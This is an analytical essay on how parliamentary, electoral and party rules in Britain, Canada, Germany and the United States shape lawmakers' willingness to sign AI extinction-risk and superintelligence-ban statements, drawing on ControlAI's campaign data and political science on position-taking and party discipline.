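# How political institutions shape lawmakers' willingness to sign AI extinction-risk statements

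## What lawmakers are asked to sign, and the parliaments they sit in

Since late 2024, campaigners have asked legislators in several democracies to sign public statements about superintelligence, meaning artificial intelligence that outperforms humans across most cognitive tasks. An extinction-risk statement says that advanced AI could cause human extinction. A prohibition pledge also calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. The chief organiser is ControlAI, a non-profit founded in 2023 that works in Britain, the United States, Canada and Germany. By August 2026 it claimed more than 125 supporters among British lawmakers and more than 30 among Canadian ones on its website's front page, *Superintelligent AI*. It has published no comparable list for the United States, and its German page named one supporter in April 2026.

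Legislators in these countries win and keep their seats in very different ways. Many depend on a party that tells them how to vote, others depend on primary voters and donors, and members of appointed chambers never face an election. No known study has tested whether these differences explain the uneven spread of signatures on AI statements, so much of the evidence has to come from research on how lawmakers behave on other issues. Comparison is also difficult because lawmakers in different countries have been asked to sign different texts.

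### The statements

The later texts are modelled on the *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published in May 2023. It is one sentence long: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as "pandemics and nuclear war". The organisers wanted to make it easier to voice concern about the most severe risks and to show how many people shared it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern machine learning, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. One member of the US House of Representatives, Ted Lieu, also signed. The statement contains no policy proposal and is addressed to no one, so people who disagree about the remedy could all sign it.

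On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, launched a call to ban superintelligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable, and until the public strongly supports it. Extinction appears only in a context note above the statement, at the end of a list of concerns that begins with economic obsolescence. Both politicians and members of the public can sign. Most of the political figures Hardin (2026) named on the institute's behalf in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* are out of office, including Steve Bannon, Susan Rice and the former Irish president Mary Robinson. Hardin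 also quoted one signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who said the proposal was not a ban or a moratorium "in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures, so signatories evidently have some room to interpret "prohibition" differently.

ControlAI wrote separate texts for separate parliaments. Its *Campaign Statement* for Britain opens by reporting that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction a global priority. It then contrasts specialised AI, which it says benefits growth and public services, with superintelligent systems, which it says "would compromise national and global security". It ends with its request, saying that the United Kingdom can have the benefits and limit the risks by "delivering on its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". Labour made that promise in its manifesto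 for the 2024 general election, which it won. The manifesto committed the party to binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, so a Labour member who signs is asking their own party's government to keep its promise.

Canadian signatories ask for much more. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* for Canada defines superintelligent AI as systems that can, acting on their own, endanger national security, evade human control and "upend international stability". It says that experts and company heads have warned of "an extinction risk on par with nuclear war", yet several efforts to build such systems are under way. It therefore calls on Canada to negotiate a "trust but verify" agreement with other countries that would ban anyone from developing such systems. The phrase comes from nuclear arms control, where it referred to agreements backed by inspection.

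The April 2026 copy of ControlAI's German page, *Campaign Statement*, repeats the Canadian text with "Germans" in place of "Canadians". The page looks unfinished, since the request still begins "Canada should negotiate" and the invitation below it is addressed to members of the House of Lords. A short list of German names under such a page is therefore weak evidence about German politics.

| Text | Where the extinction risk appears | Meaning of superintelligence | What signatories call for |
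|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety, 2023 | In the signatories' own voice | Not mentioned | Global priority for the risk; no policy |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | In a note of context | AI that can "significantly outperform all humans" on nearly all cognitive tasks | Prohibition until scientists agree it is safe and the public accepts it |
| ControlAI, Britain | As a warning from experts and company heads | No definition; a threat to security | Binding regulation, as the government promised |
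| ControlAI, Canada | As a warning from experts and company heads | AI able to compromise national security and escape oversight | An international regime to prohibit it |
| ControlAI, Germany | As in Canada | As in Canada | As in Canada, with Canada still named |

British and Canadian signatures therefore do not measure the same willingness. Only the Canadian text is a prohibition pledge, which is probably harder to sign. If proportionally fewer Canadians sign, the wording might explain the difference even if Canada's institutions have no effect. The Canadian definition may offset some of this, because it includes the danger in the term itself, and a reader who accepts it has already granted most of the case for a ban. Lawmakers who sign either text endorse a document in which other people have said that AI may kill everyone. That is easier to defend to a sceptical colleague or journalist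 than making the claim on their own authority.

The British campaign has also moved on from its own statement. García Martínez, who worked on it as a ControlAI adviser, writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that conversations turned to the case for prohibition once parliamentarians knew the subject better. Bills to ban superintelligence followed in Britain and the United States in September 2026 (Perrigo, 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*). More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister to support the British bill (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Their request is a different act of support from signing the older statement, even where the same people did both.

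### What a signature commits a lawmaker to

Signing does not legally commit lawmakers to anything. The British page invites MPs and peers to have their "name and face" appear as supporters, and they can sign up by email. No parliamentary official records the signature. Signatories can still vote against an AI bill, and the only penalty is whatever embarrassment ControlAI or the press can cause. They do, however, give up the option of having no public position.

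García Martínez calls a public stance a "tangible, verifiable signal" that a lawmaker understands the issue, cares about it and wants others to know. A signature really verifies only that the lawmaker wants others to know. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, ControlAI's leaders Miotti, Amadori and Alfour explain that the 2023 statement has not been enough partly because politicians are unmoved by an expert who signed a single statement once. There is no obvious reason to give a politician's single signature more weight.

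In *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, lgonza compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and rated the size of its request "high". The post's co-authors belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI, a conflict of interest they declare. The low end of their scale is the early day motion, which members of the House of Commons sign to register an opinion and which the House rarely debates. The high end is public support for specific legislation. The British statement is not attached to any bill, so the "high" rating seems too high on that scale.

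Still, signing looked risky at first. When García Martínez and her colleagues showed a draft to MPs and staff, they heard repeatedly that nobody would sign anything with the word "extinction" in it. lgonza adds that, when the campaign began, Lieu was the only sitting legislator anywhere who had signed a statement on AI extinction risk. The MPs and staff were wrong, but they knew Parliament well, and they feared ridicule, which has little to do with legislation.

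A signature can also record a party's collective decision rather than an individual's. One entry on the Canadian page reads "Martin Champoux MP, on behalf of the MPs of Bloc Québécois", the party that contests seats only in Quebec. Readers cannot tell from the entry how keen each of those MPs was to sign.

### How the campaign collects signatures

ControlAI began in Britain in the autumn or early winter of 2024, without contacts in Parliament. Its staff first looked for members with an interest in AI, but this was slow, according to *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025). They then messaged lawmakers who had never heard of them and sent repeated reminders to those who did not answer. Those who agreed to meet got a briefing of about 45 minutes. García Martínez estimates that 80 to 85 per cent of the parliamentarians she met were only somewhat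 familiar with AI. MPs typically had three to five staff, mostly busy with constituents' problems, and some peers had none, so few offices could have researched the issue without help.

The adviser opens the meeting by handing over the 2023 statement and its list of signatories, rather than by asserting that AI could end humanity. She lets the lawmaker read the names, then explains what might worry such people. She uses press articles and opinion polls to show that the public cares, and ends by asking the lawmaker to support the campaign and introduce her to colleagues. Miotti and colleagues explain that the campaign statement was a way to make these conversations build on one another, since each name makes the subject more credible to the next lawmaker and the total gives staff a number to increase.

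ControlAI asks lawmakers to do more after they sign. It keeps a separate tally of public declarations, meaning speeches, articles and interviews in which a lawmaker it has briefed refers explicitly to extinction risk or to preventing superintelligence. It also helps supporters ask parliamentary questions, secure debates and draft amendments. Constituents also press lawmakers through an email tool on ControlAI's website, though lgonza credits their messages with only about five to ten of the British signatures.

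By February 2026 García Martínez had given 140 introductory briefings in Britain, 42 per cent for MPs, 35 per cent for peers and 22 per cent for members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, or for their staff. She recalls that the first ten or so supporters were the hardest to win, and that the list then grew steadily until it reached 40 or 50 names, when supporters began to recruit each other. If she is right, lawmakers influence each other's decisions to sign, and a parliament where the campaign started early will have more signatures for that reason alone.

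ControlAI's effort has also varied by country. About three advisers worked on the British parliaments. Miotti (2026), ControlAI's chief executive, put the staff in Canada and Germany at one person each in March 2026. In the United States, ControlAI had roughly one person for most of its first months, and much of the contact was with congressional staff.

The American campaign differs in what it asks of lawmakers as well as in size. ControlAI describes its US work as briefings on extinction risk and the need for a global prohibition, and mentions no statement for members of Congress to sign. Miotti writes in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that the group has circulated a draft bill to offices in both parties. The lack of an American list of signatories therefore does not show that members refused to sign. Members who want to take a position have to do so through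 a bill, a speech or someone else's open letter.

### The parliaments

The British House of Commons has 650 members, each elected by a single district where the candidate with the most votes wins. Parties maintain discipline through the whip, a word for both a party's instruction on how to vote and the officer who enforces it. An MP who defies the whip on an important vote may lose the chance of promotion or, in serious cases, membership of the parliamentary party. Ministers must also follow collective responsibility, the convention that they support government policy in public or resign. Backbenchers, who hold neither a government nor an opposition front-bench post, are free of that convention and often have their own interests to pursue. Parliament does not vote on campaign statements, so no formal whip applies to them, although a party can show its displeasure in other ways.

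Members of the House of Lords, or peers, do not face election. Most are appointed for life. Some Church of England bishops sit because of their office, and some peers have sat by inheritance. The parties have whips in the Lords, but they have little to threaten peers with, since no peer needs a party's nomination to keep the seat. Crossbenchers belong to no party group and receive no voting instructions. Collective responsibility covers government ministers in the Lords as it does those in the Commons.

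Canada adapted the British system. Its House of Commons has 343 members from single-member districts, and party discipline is generally tighter than at Westminster. Candidates need the endorsement of the party leader, or of someone the party designates, to appear on the ballot under the party's name, which gives the party leverage over members who want to run again. The 105 senators are appointed on the prime minister's advice and may serve until age 75. Most now sit in groups that do not whip votes, such as the Independent Senators Group and the Canadian Senators Group, while the Conservatives have kept a party caucus.

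The US Congress has no front bench in the British sense, because the Constitution bars its members from holding executive office. All 435 seats in the House of Representatives are up for election every two years, while the 100 senators serve six-year terms. Party leaders cannot simply drop a disobedient member, because voters choose each party's candidate in primary elections. Candidates raise their own campaign money. Super PACs may also help or hurt them. These committees can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. American legislators are therefore less bound to their party than Canadian ones and more exposed to anyone who can finance a challenger.

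Germany elects the Bundestag by a mixed-member system, in which some members win districts and others enter from party lists. Each voter casts one vote for a candidate in one of 299 districts and another for a party's list in their federal state. The list vote determines how many of the 630 seats each party gets. Under a 2023 reform, a district winner goes without a seat if the list vote does not entitle their party to enough seats. The lists are closed, so the party sets the order in which its candidates win seats and voters cannot change it. Many candidates run both in a district and on a list, and a high list place can still get them into the Bundestag if they lose the district. Under the constitution, members are bound only by their conscience, but in practice the parliamentary groups nearly always vote together.

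In a pure closed-list system, candidates do not win districts individually. Spain elects its lower house this way, province by province, and Israel elects the Knesset from a single national list for each party. A lawmaker who annoys the people who draw up the list can be moved down it and lose their seat, whatever voters think of them. Those people are not always the party's leaders. Some Israeli parties let their members rank the candidates in primaries, which leaves the leader with less control over the list.

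None of the four national parliaments where ControlAI reports briefings is of this type. The closest is the Welsh parliament, the Senedd, which switched to closed lists at the May 2026 election. The Welsh names on ControlAI's British list date from before the switch, when two-thirds of its members represented single-member districts.

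## Theory: what a signature costs and earns a lawmaker

Signing an AI statement has no legal effect, so what a lawmaker gains or loses by signing depends on how voters, party leaders, colleagues and donors react. Four works of political science explain how electoral and party rules strengthen or weaken these groups' influence over lawmakers. All four predate the AI campaigns and deal mainly with elections and parliamentary votes, so any conclusions drawn from them about AI signatures are inferences.

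### Signing as position-taking

In *Congress* (1974), Mayhew described three things members of the US Congress do to win re-election. They advertise, spreading their name with little mention of issues. They claim credit, persuading people that they personally got the government to do something. And they take positions, which he defined as "the public enunciation of a judgmental statement" on anything likely to interest people active in politics. A position-taker is "a speaker rather than a doer" because the statement has to please people, whether or not policy follows.

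Signing an extinction-risk statement is position-taking. A lawmaker can hardly claim credit for preventing a catastrophe that has not happened. Mayhew doubted that members earn much credit from the wider public even for real national achievements, because hundreds of colleagues share in them and voters cannot easily check who did what. *Credit Claiming and Accountability* (2025), a working paper from the Center for Effective Lawmaking, adds that Americans respond well to the credit claims they see, but that few claims reach the public. Voters are probably even less likely to notice a name on a campaign group's website. Most signatories should therefore expect little reward from ordinary voters, though they may get some from activists, journalists or donors who follow the subject.

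Signing also differs from voting. Members of Congress cannot easily avoid roll calls, the recorded votes on which most studies of position-taking rely, according to *Beyond the Roll-Call Arena*, but they can ignore a petition. Mayhew observed that away from roll calls, members usually fit their words to the audience, making strong declarations where constituents agree and vague ones where constituents are divided or unsure. Lawmakers who sign a campaign statement lose this freedom because they cannot soften its text first. A lawmaker who does not know what constituents think about superintelligence therefore has a reason not to sign, even if they would happily give a speech about AI safety.

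Mayhew distinguished between statements about what government should achieve and statements about how it should do so. The Center for AI Safety's sentence states only an aim, avoiding extinction, which hardly anyone opposes. The Canadian prohibition pledge also commits signatories to a method, which gives opponents something specific to attack. The British statement names a method too, but the governing party has already promised it.

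Some of Mayhew's examples are petitions, and they show that signing can help or hurt. In 1956 two members of Congress from North Carolina refused to sign the Southern Manifesto, a protest against court rulings on school desegregation, and lost their primaries straight afterwards. Other southerners concluded that it was too risky to depart from the hard line. House Republicans who signed an early petition for Barry Goldwater, the party's losing presidential candidate in 1964, seem to have expected it to help them, but their share of the vote fell significantly further that year than that of Republicans who had not signed. The petition may not account for the whole difference, because the signers were probably more conservative than their colleagues to begin with, and Mayhew also reports an estimate that an extremely conservative Republican did at least six points worse than an unusually liberal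 one would have done in the same district.

Refusing to sign can also hurt a lawmaker politically. In early 1973, 76 senators backed a measure to block trade concessions to the Soviet Union until it let Jews emigrate without paying high exit fees. One senator explained that signing offended nobody, while not signing might offend Jewish voters at home. Refusing to sign an AI statement does a lawmaker very little harm unless some group is ready to make an issue of it.

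### Ballot rules and the personal vote

Voters can reward or punish a lawmaker's own positions only if the ballot allows it. *Incentives to Cultivate a Personal Vote* (Carey and Shugart, 1995) ranks electoral systems by how much candidates gain from a personal reputation, as distinct from their party's. All of a party's candidates benefit if the party looks coherent, but each may also gain by departing from its line. Party leaders can prevent such departures only if they can punish them, which depends largely on electoral rules.

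Carey and Shugart scored each electoral system 0, 1 or 2 on three variables. A higher score means a stronger incentive to build a personal reputation.

- **Ballot:** 0 if leaders choose the candidates and voters cannot change their order, 1 if leaders choose the candidates but voters can pick among them, 2 if leaders control neither.
- **Pool:** 0 if a vote for any candidate counts towards the whole party's seats, 1 if it helps only a faction or can pass to other candidates, 2 if it counts for that candidate alone.
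- **Votes:** 0 if each voter has one vote for a party, 1 if they have several votes, at once or in successive rounds, 2 if they have one vote for a candidate or faction.

This gives 27 combinations. Carey and Shugart excluded thirteen as contradictory and one as implausible, then ranked the other thirteen. Because the effect of one variable depends on the others, they did not rank the combinations by total score. The American, Japanese and Colombian systems of the early 1990s all total five, for example, but have three different ranks.

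| Place (1 = weakest incentive) | Ballot, pool, votes | How candidates win | Examples from the early 1990s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0 | Party fixes the candidates; one round | Britain, Israel, Spain |
| 2 | 0, 0, 1 | Party fixes the candidates; two rounds | France |
| 5 | 1, 0, 2 | Party picks the list; voters choose one name on it | Chile, Poland |
| 10 | 2, 2, 1 | Primary, then general election | United States |
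| 11 | 1, 2, 2 | Party endorses several rivals in one district; voters choose one | Japan |
| 13 | 2, 2, 2 | As in Japan, but anyone may use the party's name | Philippines, in single-member districts |

In both Britain and the United States, the candidate with the most votes usually wins a single-member district. The United States ranks nine places higher than Britain because it holds primaries.

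Carey and Shugart left the fourth variable, the number of seats in a district, out of the ranking because its effect changes direction depending on whether candidates of the same party compete with each other for votes. Where they do, more seats mean more rivals, and each candidate has to stand out from them. On a closed list, more seats mean more names, so voters have less reason to care about any one of them. A British MP is the party's only candidate in the district and so gains more from being known than a member of the Knesset does, although Britain and Israel tie for the lowest place in the ranking. By the same reasoning, Canadian MPs and German district members should be close to British MPs, and German list members closer to members of the Knesset.

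The ranking does not cover peers or Canadian senators, because it assumes that politicians want to be re-elected. It also leaves out whether the government depends on parliament's support to stay in office. Carey and Shugart expected this dependence to make the party's reputation matter more, which would widen the gap between Britain and the United States.

Lawmakers with an incentive to build a personal reputation may have better ways to do it than signing an AI statement. American scholars usually associate the personal vote with help for constituents and public money for the district, so a new bridge may do more for a member than a signature. Where voters judge candidates individually, they will also hold an embarrassing signature against the individual, so rules that increase the credit for signing should also increase the blame for seeming alarmist.

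### Party leaders and other principals

Carey (2007), in *Competing Principals, Political Institutions, and Party Unity in Legislative Voting*, asked when legislators listen to someone other than their party leaders. A principal is anyone who can make demands of a legislator and back them with something the legislator needs. Party leaders control committee posts, staff and office space, and in many countries nominations too. In an earlier version, *Political Institutions, Competing Principals, and Party Unity in Legislative Voting* (2005), Carey argued that party leaders might have to compete with voters where candidates of the same party run against each other, with regional parties in federations, and with an elected president within the president's own party. In a parliamentary system, the leaders of a governing party in parliament are also the government, so its members should be more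 united than the opposition. Voting records from 17 countries supported Carey on voters, presidents and governing parties, but only partly on federations.

Super PACs are not among the principals he tested, but they fit the definition because they can provide or destroy something an American legislator needs. A competing principal makes it easier for a lawmaker to defy the party, but it doesn't make the lawmaker more likely to sign. American members are less bound by their leaders than British ones, and they may use that freedom to please a donor who dislikes AI regulation.

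A signature may also be easier to give than a vote. Kirkland and Harden (2016), in *Representation, Competing Principals, and Waffling on Bills in U.S. Legislatures*, compared cosponsorship with final votes in 46 state lower chambers and the US House. Lawmakers under conflicting pressures were more likely to back a bill and later change their position, especially if they belonged to the majority party. Lawmakers under similar pressure might sign an AI statement but not vote for the bill that follows.

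Kam's *Party Discipline and Parliamentary Politics* (2009) argues that voters in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand have become less attached to parties and more inclined to reward MPs who show independence. Leaders respond by offering promotion and threatening discipline, and in the long run they rely on MPs to absorb the party's norms. An ambitious backbencher therefore has more to lose by signing than one who no longer expects a ministerial job, even if both hold the same view of AI.

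Party leaders have reasons to mind a public statement even if it changes no votes. Several MPs told Kam that for each colleague who rebels or speaks out in the media, people assume ten more are unhappy. He also found that a one-point rise in the percentage of parliamentary votes on which a party had rebels was associated with a 0.2-point fall in its vote share at the next election, though he acknowledged doubts about which caused which.

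Kam defines dissent to include speaking out against one's own party as well as voting against it. Signing an AI statement is therefore dissent only if it contradicts the party's line. A Labour backbencher who signs the British statement can claim to be defending the party's own manifesto. Kam also distinguishes cohesion, where members act together, from discipline, where leaders use sanctions or rewards to make them do so. A party may therefore have few signatories because its MPs dismiss the extinction risk, even if its whips would let them sign.

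Similar institutions can also produce very different habits. According to Kam, British Labour and the Canadian Liberals each had at least one rebel in 8.8 per cent of whipped votes from 1950 to 2004, compared with 0.03 per cent for Labor in the Australian lower house. These figures do not count the rebels in each vote, so Canadian parties may still be more disciplined than British ones. But they make it risky to infer the party penalty from a country's constitution.

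Mayhew thought that American parties served their members best by leaving them alone, and that they generally did. *Mr. Mayhew, Meet Mr. DeLay* (Abramowitz 2002) opens with that passage and discusses how Congress had changed since. The title refers to Tom DeLay, then the House Republican whip, who was known for enforcing party unity. The assumption that American parties impose only a low penalty on their members may therefore be out of date.

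### A decision rule

The rule below is a simple illustration of how these pressures combine, and none of the authors above proposed it. A lawmaker signs if

**C + E > L + A + p × d × V**

C is conviction, or how much the lawmaker values signing the statement for its own sake. E is the electoral benefit they expect, L is the penalty they expect from their party, and A is the harm from seeming alarmist. The last term is the expected loss from hostile campaign money, where p is the chance that opponents spend against the lawmaker because of the signature, d is how much that spending would reduce the chance of re-election, and V is the value of the seat to the lawmaker. All the variables except p and d are in the same arbitrary units.

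Suppose four lawmakers are equally convinced (C = 5), equally afraid of seeming alarmist (A = 2), and each value their seat at 100. All the numbers in this example are invented, and the remaining ones differ between the lawmakers only because their institutions differ.

| Lawmaker | C + E | L + A | p × d × V | Gain or loss from signing | Least conviction needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backbencher in a safe British seat | 5 + 1 | 2 + 2 | 0.02 × 0.01 × 100 = 0.02 | +1.98 | 3.02 |
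| Life peer | 5 + 0 | 0.5 + 2 | 0 × 0 × 100 = 0 | +2.50 | 2.50 |
| US House member facing a primary | 5 + 2 | 0.5 + 2 | 0.3 × 0.2 × 100 = 6 | −1.50 | 6.50 |
| Closed-list member | 5 + 0.5 | 6 + 2 | 0.02 × 0.01 × 100 = 0.02 | −2.52 | 7.52 |

The backbencher and the peer sign. The peer earns no electoral credit but has no seat to lose. The House member has the most to gain from voters and little to fear from party leaders, but does not sign. A 30 per cent chance of a hostile campaign, which would cut the chance of re-election by 20 percentage points, outweighs those advantages. The House member would sign if the chance of a hostile campaign fell below 22.5 per cent.

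A party can punish a closed-list member itself, without anyone spending money against them. The penalty of 6 might consist of a 10 per cent chance of demotion to a list place that halves the chance of re-election, an expected loss of 0.1 × 0.5 × 100 = 5, plus 1 for lost committee posts. If the leadership is indifferent to the statement, L drops to zero and the member signs, with a margin of 3.48.

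The last column is the most useful for comparing parliaments. Institutions set the conviction a lawmaker needs to sign, but the sign-on rate also depends on how many members have it. In a hypothetical example, the House of Lords and the House of Representatives have 100 members each, all like the peer and the House member in the table. In each chamber, ten members have a conviction of 8, twenty have 5 and seventy have 1, so thirty peers and ten House members sign. If ControlAI's briefings then raise twenty more members in each chamber from 1 to 5, the Lords reaches fifty signatures and the House stays at ten. The briefings' conversion rates differ even though they were equally persuasive in both chambers. If nobody had a conviction above 2, neither chamber would have any signatures, despite their different institutions.

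Some of the terms also change as the list of signatories grows. Seeming alarmist should hurt a lawmaker less when others have signed too, which fits García Martínez's recollection that the first ten or so British supporters were the hardest to win. A chamber where a few members can safely sign first may therefore end up with far more signatories than one whose rules are only slightly less favourable. The risk of facing a hostile campaign may also fall. If opponents can afford three campaigns and choose their targets at random, each of ten signatories faces a 0.3 probability of attack. With thirty signatories the probability is 0.1, and the House member in the table signs. Real donors, however, are likely to pick the members whom money can beat, and they may raise more of it if the list grows.

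The decision depends on the lawmaker's own estimates of p and d, and one defeat can change the estimates of hundreds of lawmakers. Mayhew noted that members watch each other's elections to learn which positions are safe. When Senator Joseph Tydings lost in 1970 after supporting gun control, he mostly blamed the gun lobby, which gladly took credit. One of his strategists concluded that no sane politician would touch gun control after that. A lobby can thus deter lawmakers it has never spent money against, even if it didn't really cause the defeat. Victories can have the opposite effect. In the 1930s a minimum-wage bill was stuck in a House committee until two candidates who had campaigned for it won Senate primaries in the South. Members then rushed to sign the petition that would force the bill onto the floor.

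### Where the theories are ambiguous

A lawmaker with an insecure seat has reason both to avoid attention and to seek it. Mayhew thought most members do best to keep their old positions and adopt new ones cautiously. But he suggested that a member likely to lose with the old positions may sensibly gamble on a new one, and that such members test issues for everyone else. Senator Warren Magnuson took up consumer protection after a surprisingly narrow win in 1962, and Senator Ernest Hollings, whose seat was shaky, took up the issue of hunger in 1969.

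The rule allows for both reactions. Hostile money can do little to a member who is almost certain to win. It can do the most harm in a close race, but a member with only a 10 per cent chance of re-election can lose at most those 10 percentage points. The expected loss is therefore greatest for members with middling chances, while a new issue becomes more appealing as defeat becomes more likely. Retiring members have no election to lose, so they should be the freest of all elected lawmakers to sign, unless they want another job from their party or from industry.

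In the United States, members of Congress can be vulnerable in both the primary and the general election. Mayhew describes a California Republican, William Mailliard, who voted more conservatively after 1966 and avoided a serious primary challenge. His share of the general-election vote then fell from 73 per cent in 1968 to 53 per cent in 1970, largely because of his support for the Vietnam War. Walter Baring, a Nevada Democrat, also moved to the right. He won 82.5 per cent in the general election of 1970 and lost his party's primary two years later. A signature could likewise please one electorate and annoy the other, so a lawmaker is safe only if secure in both elections.

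The effect of strong party control on the number of signatures is just as hard to predict, because a leader who can forbid members to sign can also sign for them. In New Zealand, under rules adopted in anticipation of proportional representation in 1996, party whips cast votes for all their MPs, and a member who disagrees has to reclaim their vote, as Kam explains. The Bloc Québécois entry on ControlAI's Canadian list works similarly. Under tight party control, theory therefore predicts how signatures cluster better than how many there will be. Nearly everyone in a party should sign, or nearly no one. Where members are freer, a party should have a mix of signatories and non-signatories.

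The overall comparison between Britain and the United States is also uncertain because no theory here establishes how large p and d are. Carey and Shugart's ranking and Carey's account of presidents both suggest that American members are freer to take their own positions, but they may still sign less than British backbenchers if hostile money is a serious threat. The predictions in the table assume equal conviction, the same text and the same campaign effort.

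| Comparison | Prediction | Main reason | What could reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backbenchers and ministers | Backbenchers sign more | Ministers can lose their posts | The government adopts the statement |
| Opposition and governing-party backbenchers, in parliamentary systems | Opposition members sign more | Governing parties are more united | The statement supports a government promise |
| Appointed and elected members | Appointed members sign more | They have no seat to lose | Elected members expect real credit from voters |
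| Crossbenchers and party peers | Crossbenchers sign somewhat more | No party can penalise them | A party encourages its peers to sign |
| Retiring members and those running again | Retiring members sign more | They face no further election | They want a job that the signature puts at risk |
| US members exposed to hostile money and those who are not | Exposed members sign less | p × d × V is large | Friendly money offsets it, or the list of signatories grows |
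| Closed-list members and those who win districts | Closed-list members sign by party, all or none; the total is uncertain | Leaders control their re-election | Primaries or local parties decide the list order |
| Marginal and safe seats | No clear prediction | Insecurity favours both caution and gambling | – |
| US House members and British backbenchers | No clear prediction | American parties are weaker, but money is a greater threat | – |

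## Counts of signatures by country and chamber

ControlAI's public lists of supporters allow a rough check of some of these predictions. Britain has far more signatories than Canada or Germany. But Britain, counting its devolved parliaments, also has nearly four times as many legislators as Canada, and ControlAI started in Britain about eight months earlier. The sign-on rate (signatories divided by all members of the chamber) corrects for size but not for the head start.

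The table counts the names ControlAI had put online by the dates shown. ControlAI mentions no statement for members of Congress, so the American rows use the 2023 Center for AI Safety statement instead.

| Chamber | Date of list | Signatories ÷ members | Sign-on rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| British House of Commons | 16 May 2026 | 44 ÷ 650 | 6.8% |
| House of Lords | 16 May 2026 | 44 ÷ 754 | 5.8% |
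| Scottish Parliament | 16 May 2026 | 16 ÷ 129 | 12.4% |
| Welsh Senedd | 16 May 2026 | 9 ÷ 60 | 15.0% |
| Northern Ireland Assembly | 16 May 2026 | 7 ÷ 90 | 7.8% |
| Canadian House of Commons, named MPs only | 3 June 2026 | 9 ÷ 343 | 2.6% |
| Canadian House of Commons, with all Bloc Québécois MPs | 3 June 2026 | 29 ÷ 343 | 8.5% |
| Canadian Senate | 3 June 2026 | 4 ÷ 105 | 3.8% |
| German Bundestag | 27 April 2026 | 1 ÷ 630 | 0.2% |
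| US House of Representatives | Late 2024 | 1 ÷ 435 | 0.2% |
| US Senate | Late 2024 | 0 ÷ 100 | 0% |

### Britain

On 5 May 2026 ControlAI had 125 British supporters, according to lgonza. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, almost equally split between the two Houses, and 32 in the devolved legislatures. Eleven days later ControlAI's page listed only 120 people, not counting a duplicate entry for the MP Kim Johnson. The devolved total was still 32, so the five missing supporters sat at Westminster. ControlAI may have been slow to add them, or a few may have preferred to stay off the page. Including them would raise the signing rate in each House by less than half a percentage point.

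lgonza puts the share of British parliamentarians who have signed at 8.9 per cent, without showing the calculation. Since 125 ÷ 0.089 is about 1,404, that must be roughly the number of members lgonza divided by. Taking away the 650 MPs leaves 754, a plausible size for the House of Lords, which has no fixed number of seats. There is no room in the total for the 279 members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, although their 32 signatures are among the 125. There are two ways to correct this:

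- **All five chambers:** 125 ÷ (1,404 + 279) = 7.4 per cent
- **Westminster alone:** 93 ÷ 1,404 = 6.6 per cent

The mistake matters a little for lgonza's argument, which compares the 8.9 per cent with the 6.8 per cent of local councillors who signed a pro-Palestinian pledge. On the corrected figures, similar shares signed in the two campaigns.

The table also uses 754 members for the Lords, to keep the arithmetic consistent. The Lords was larger for much of the campaign, and with 850 members its signing rate would be 5.2 per cent.

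On either figure, peers signed slightly less often than MPs, which is the opposite of what theory predicts for members who can't lose their seats at an election. Seven more signatures from peers would close the gap. ControlAI also briefed a smaller share of peers than of MPs, and García Martínez's breakdown of her first 140 briefings allows a rough adjustment for this.

| Legislature | Briefings by February 2026 | Briefings ÷ members | Signatories in May 2026 | Signatories ÷ briefings |
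|---|---|---|---|---|
| House of Commons | 59 | 9.1% | 44 | 0.75 |
| House of Lords | 49 | 6.5% | 44 | 0.90 |
| Devolved legislatures | 31 | 11.1% | 32 | 1.03 |

The Lords produced more signatures per briefing than the Commons. If ControlAI had briefed peers at the same rate as MPs, and signatures per briefing had stayed the same, it would have held about 68 briefings in the Lords and collected about 61 signatures, or 8.1 per cent of the House. That share is closer to what the theory predicts, but it supports the theory only weakly. The last column is not a conversion rate, because some people signed without a briefing and some briefings were for staff. Many peers rarely attend, so those who made time for a meeting may also have been unusually interested in AI.

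### Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland

Scotland and Wales have the highest rates in the table, probably partly because ControlAI briefed proportionally more devolved members than MPs or peers. Signing may also be less politically risky for devolved members, because AI regulation is largely a matter for Westminster. Those who sign are asking another government to act and are unlikely to contradict their own ministers.

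These two parliaments also allow a small test of whether closed lists discourage signing. Until May 2026 both used a mixed-member system, with 113 district seats between them and 76 seats filled from closed regional lists. All the members received the same request from the same campaign. Fourteen of the district members signed (12.4 per cent), as did eleven of the list members (14.5 per cent). The difference amounts to one or two people, so it is not evidence that list members are more willing to sign, but there is also no sign that they are less willing.

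Party probably explains some of this. Four of the six Scottish list members who signed were Greens, and the Scottish Greens held no district seats. The decision rule implies that leaders' control of the list gives members no reason to refuse if those leaders approve of the statement. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how list members would behave if their leaders disapproved.

Scotland and Wales elected new parliaments on 7 May 2026, two days after lgonza's count. The list of 16 May still described people who had sat in the old parliaments as members, though some may have retired or lost their seats. Unless ControlAI has since removed those who left, the more than 125 "lawmakers" it claims may include former members.

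### Briefings and conversion

The conversion rate is the share of lawmakers who sign after a briefing, among those who did not support the campaign beforehand. lgonza puts it at about 48.5 per cent for Britain, which agrees with Miotti's "1 in 2". The rate excludes people who signed by email or had agreed to sign before the meeting.

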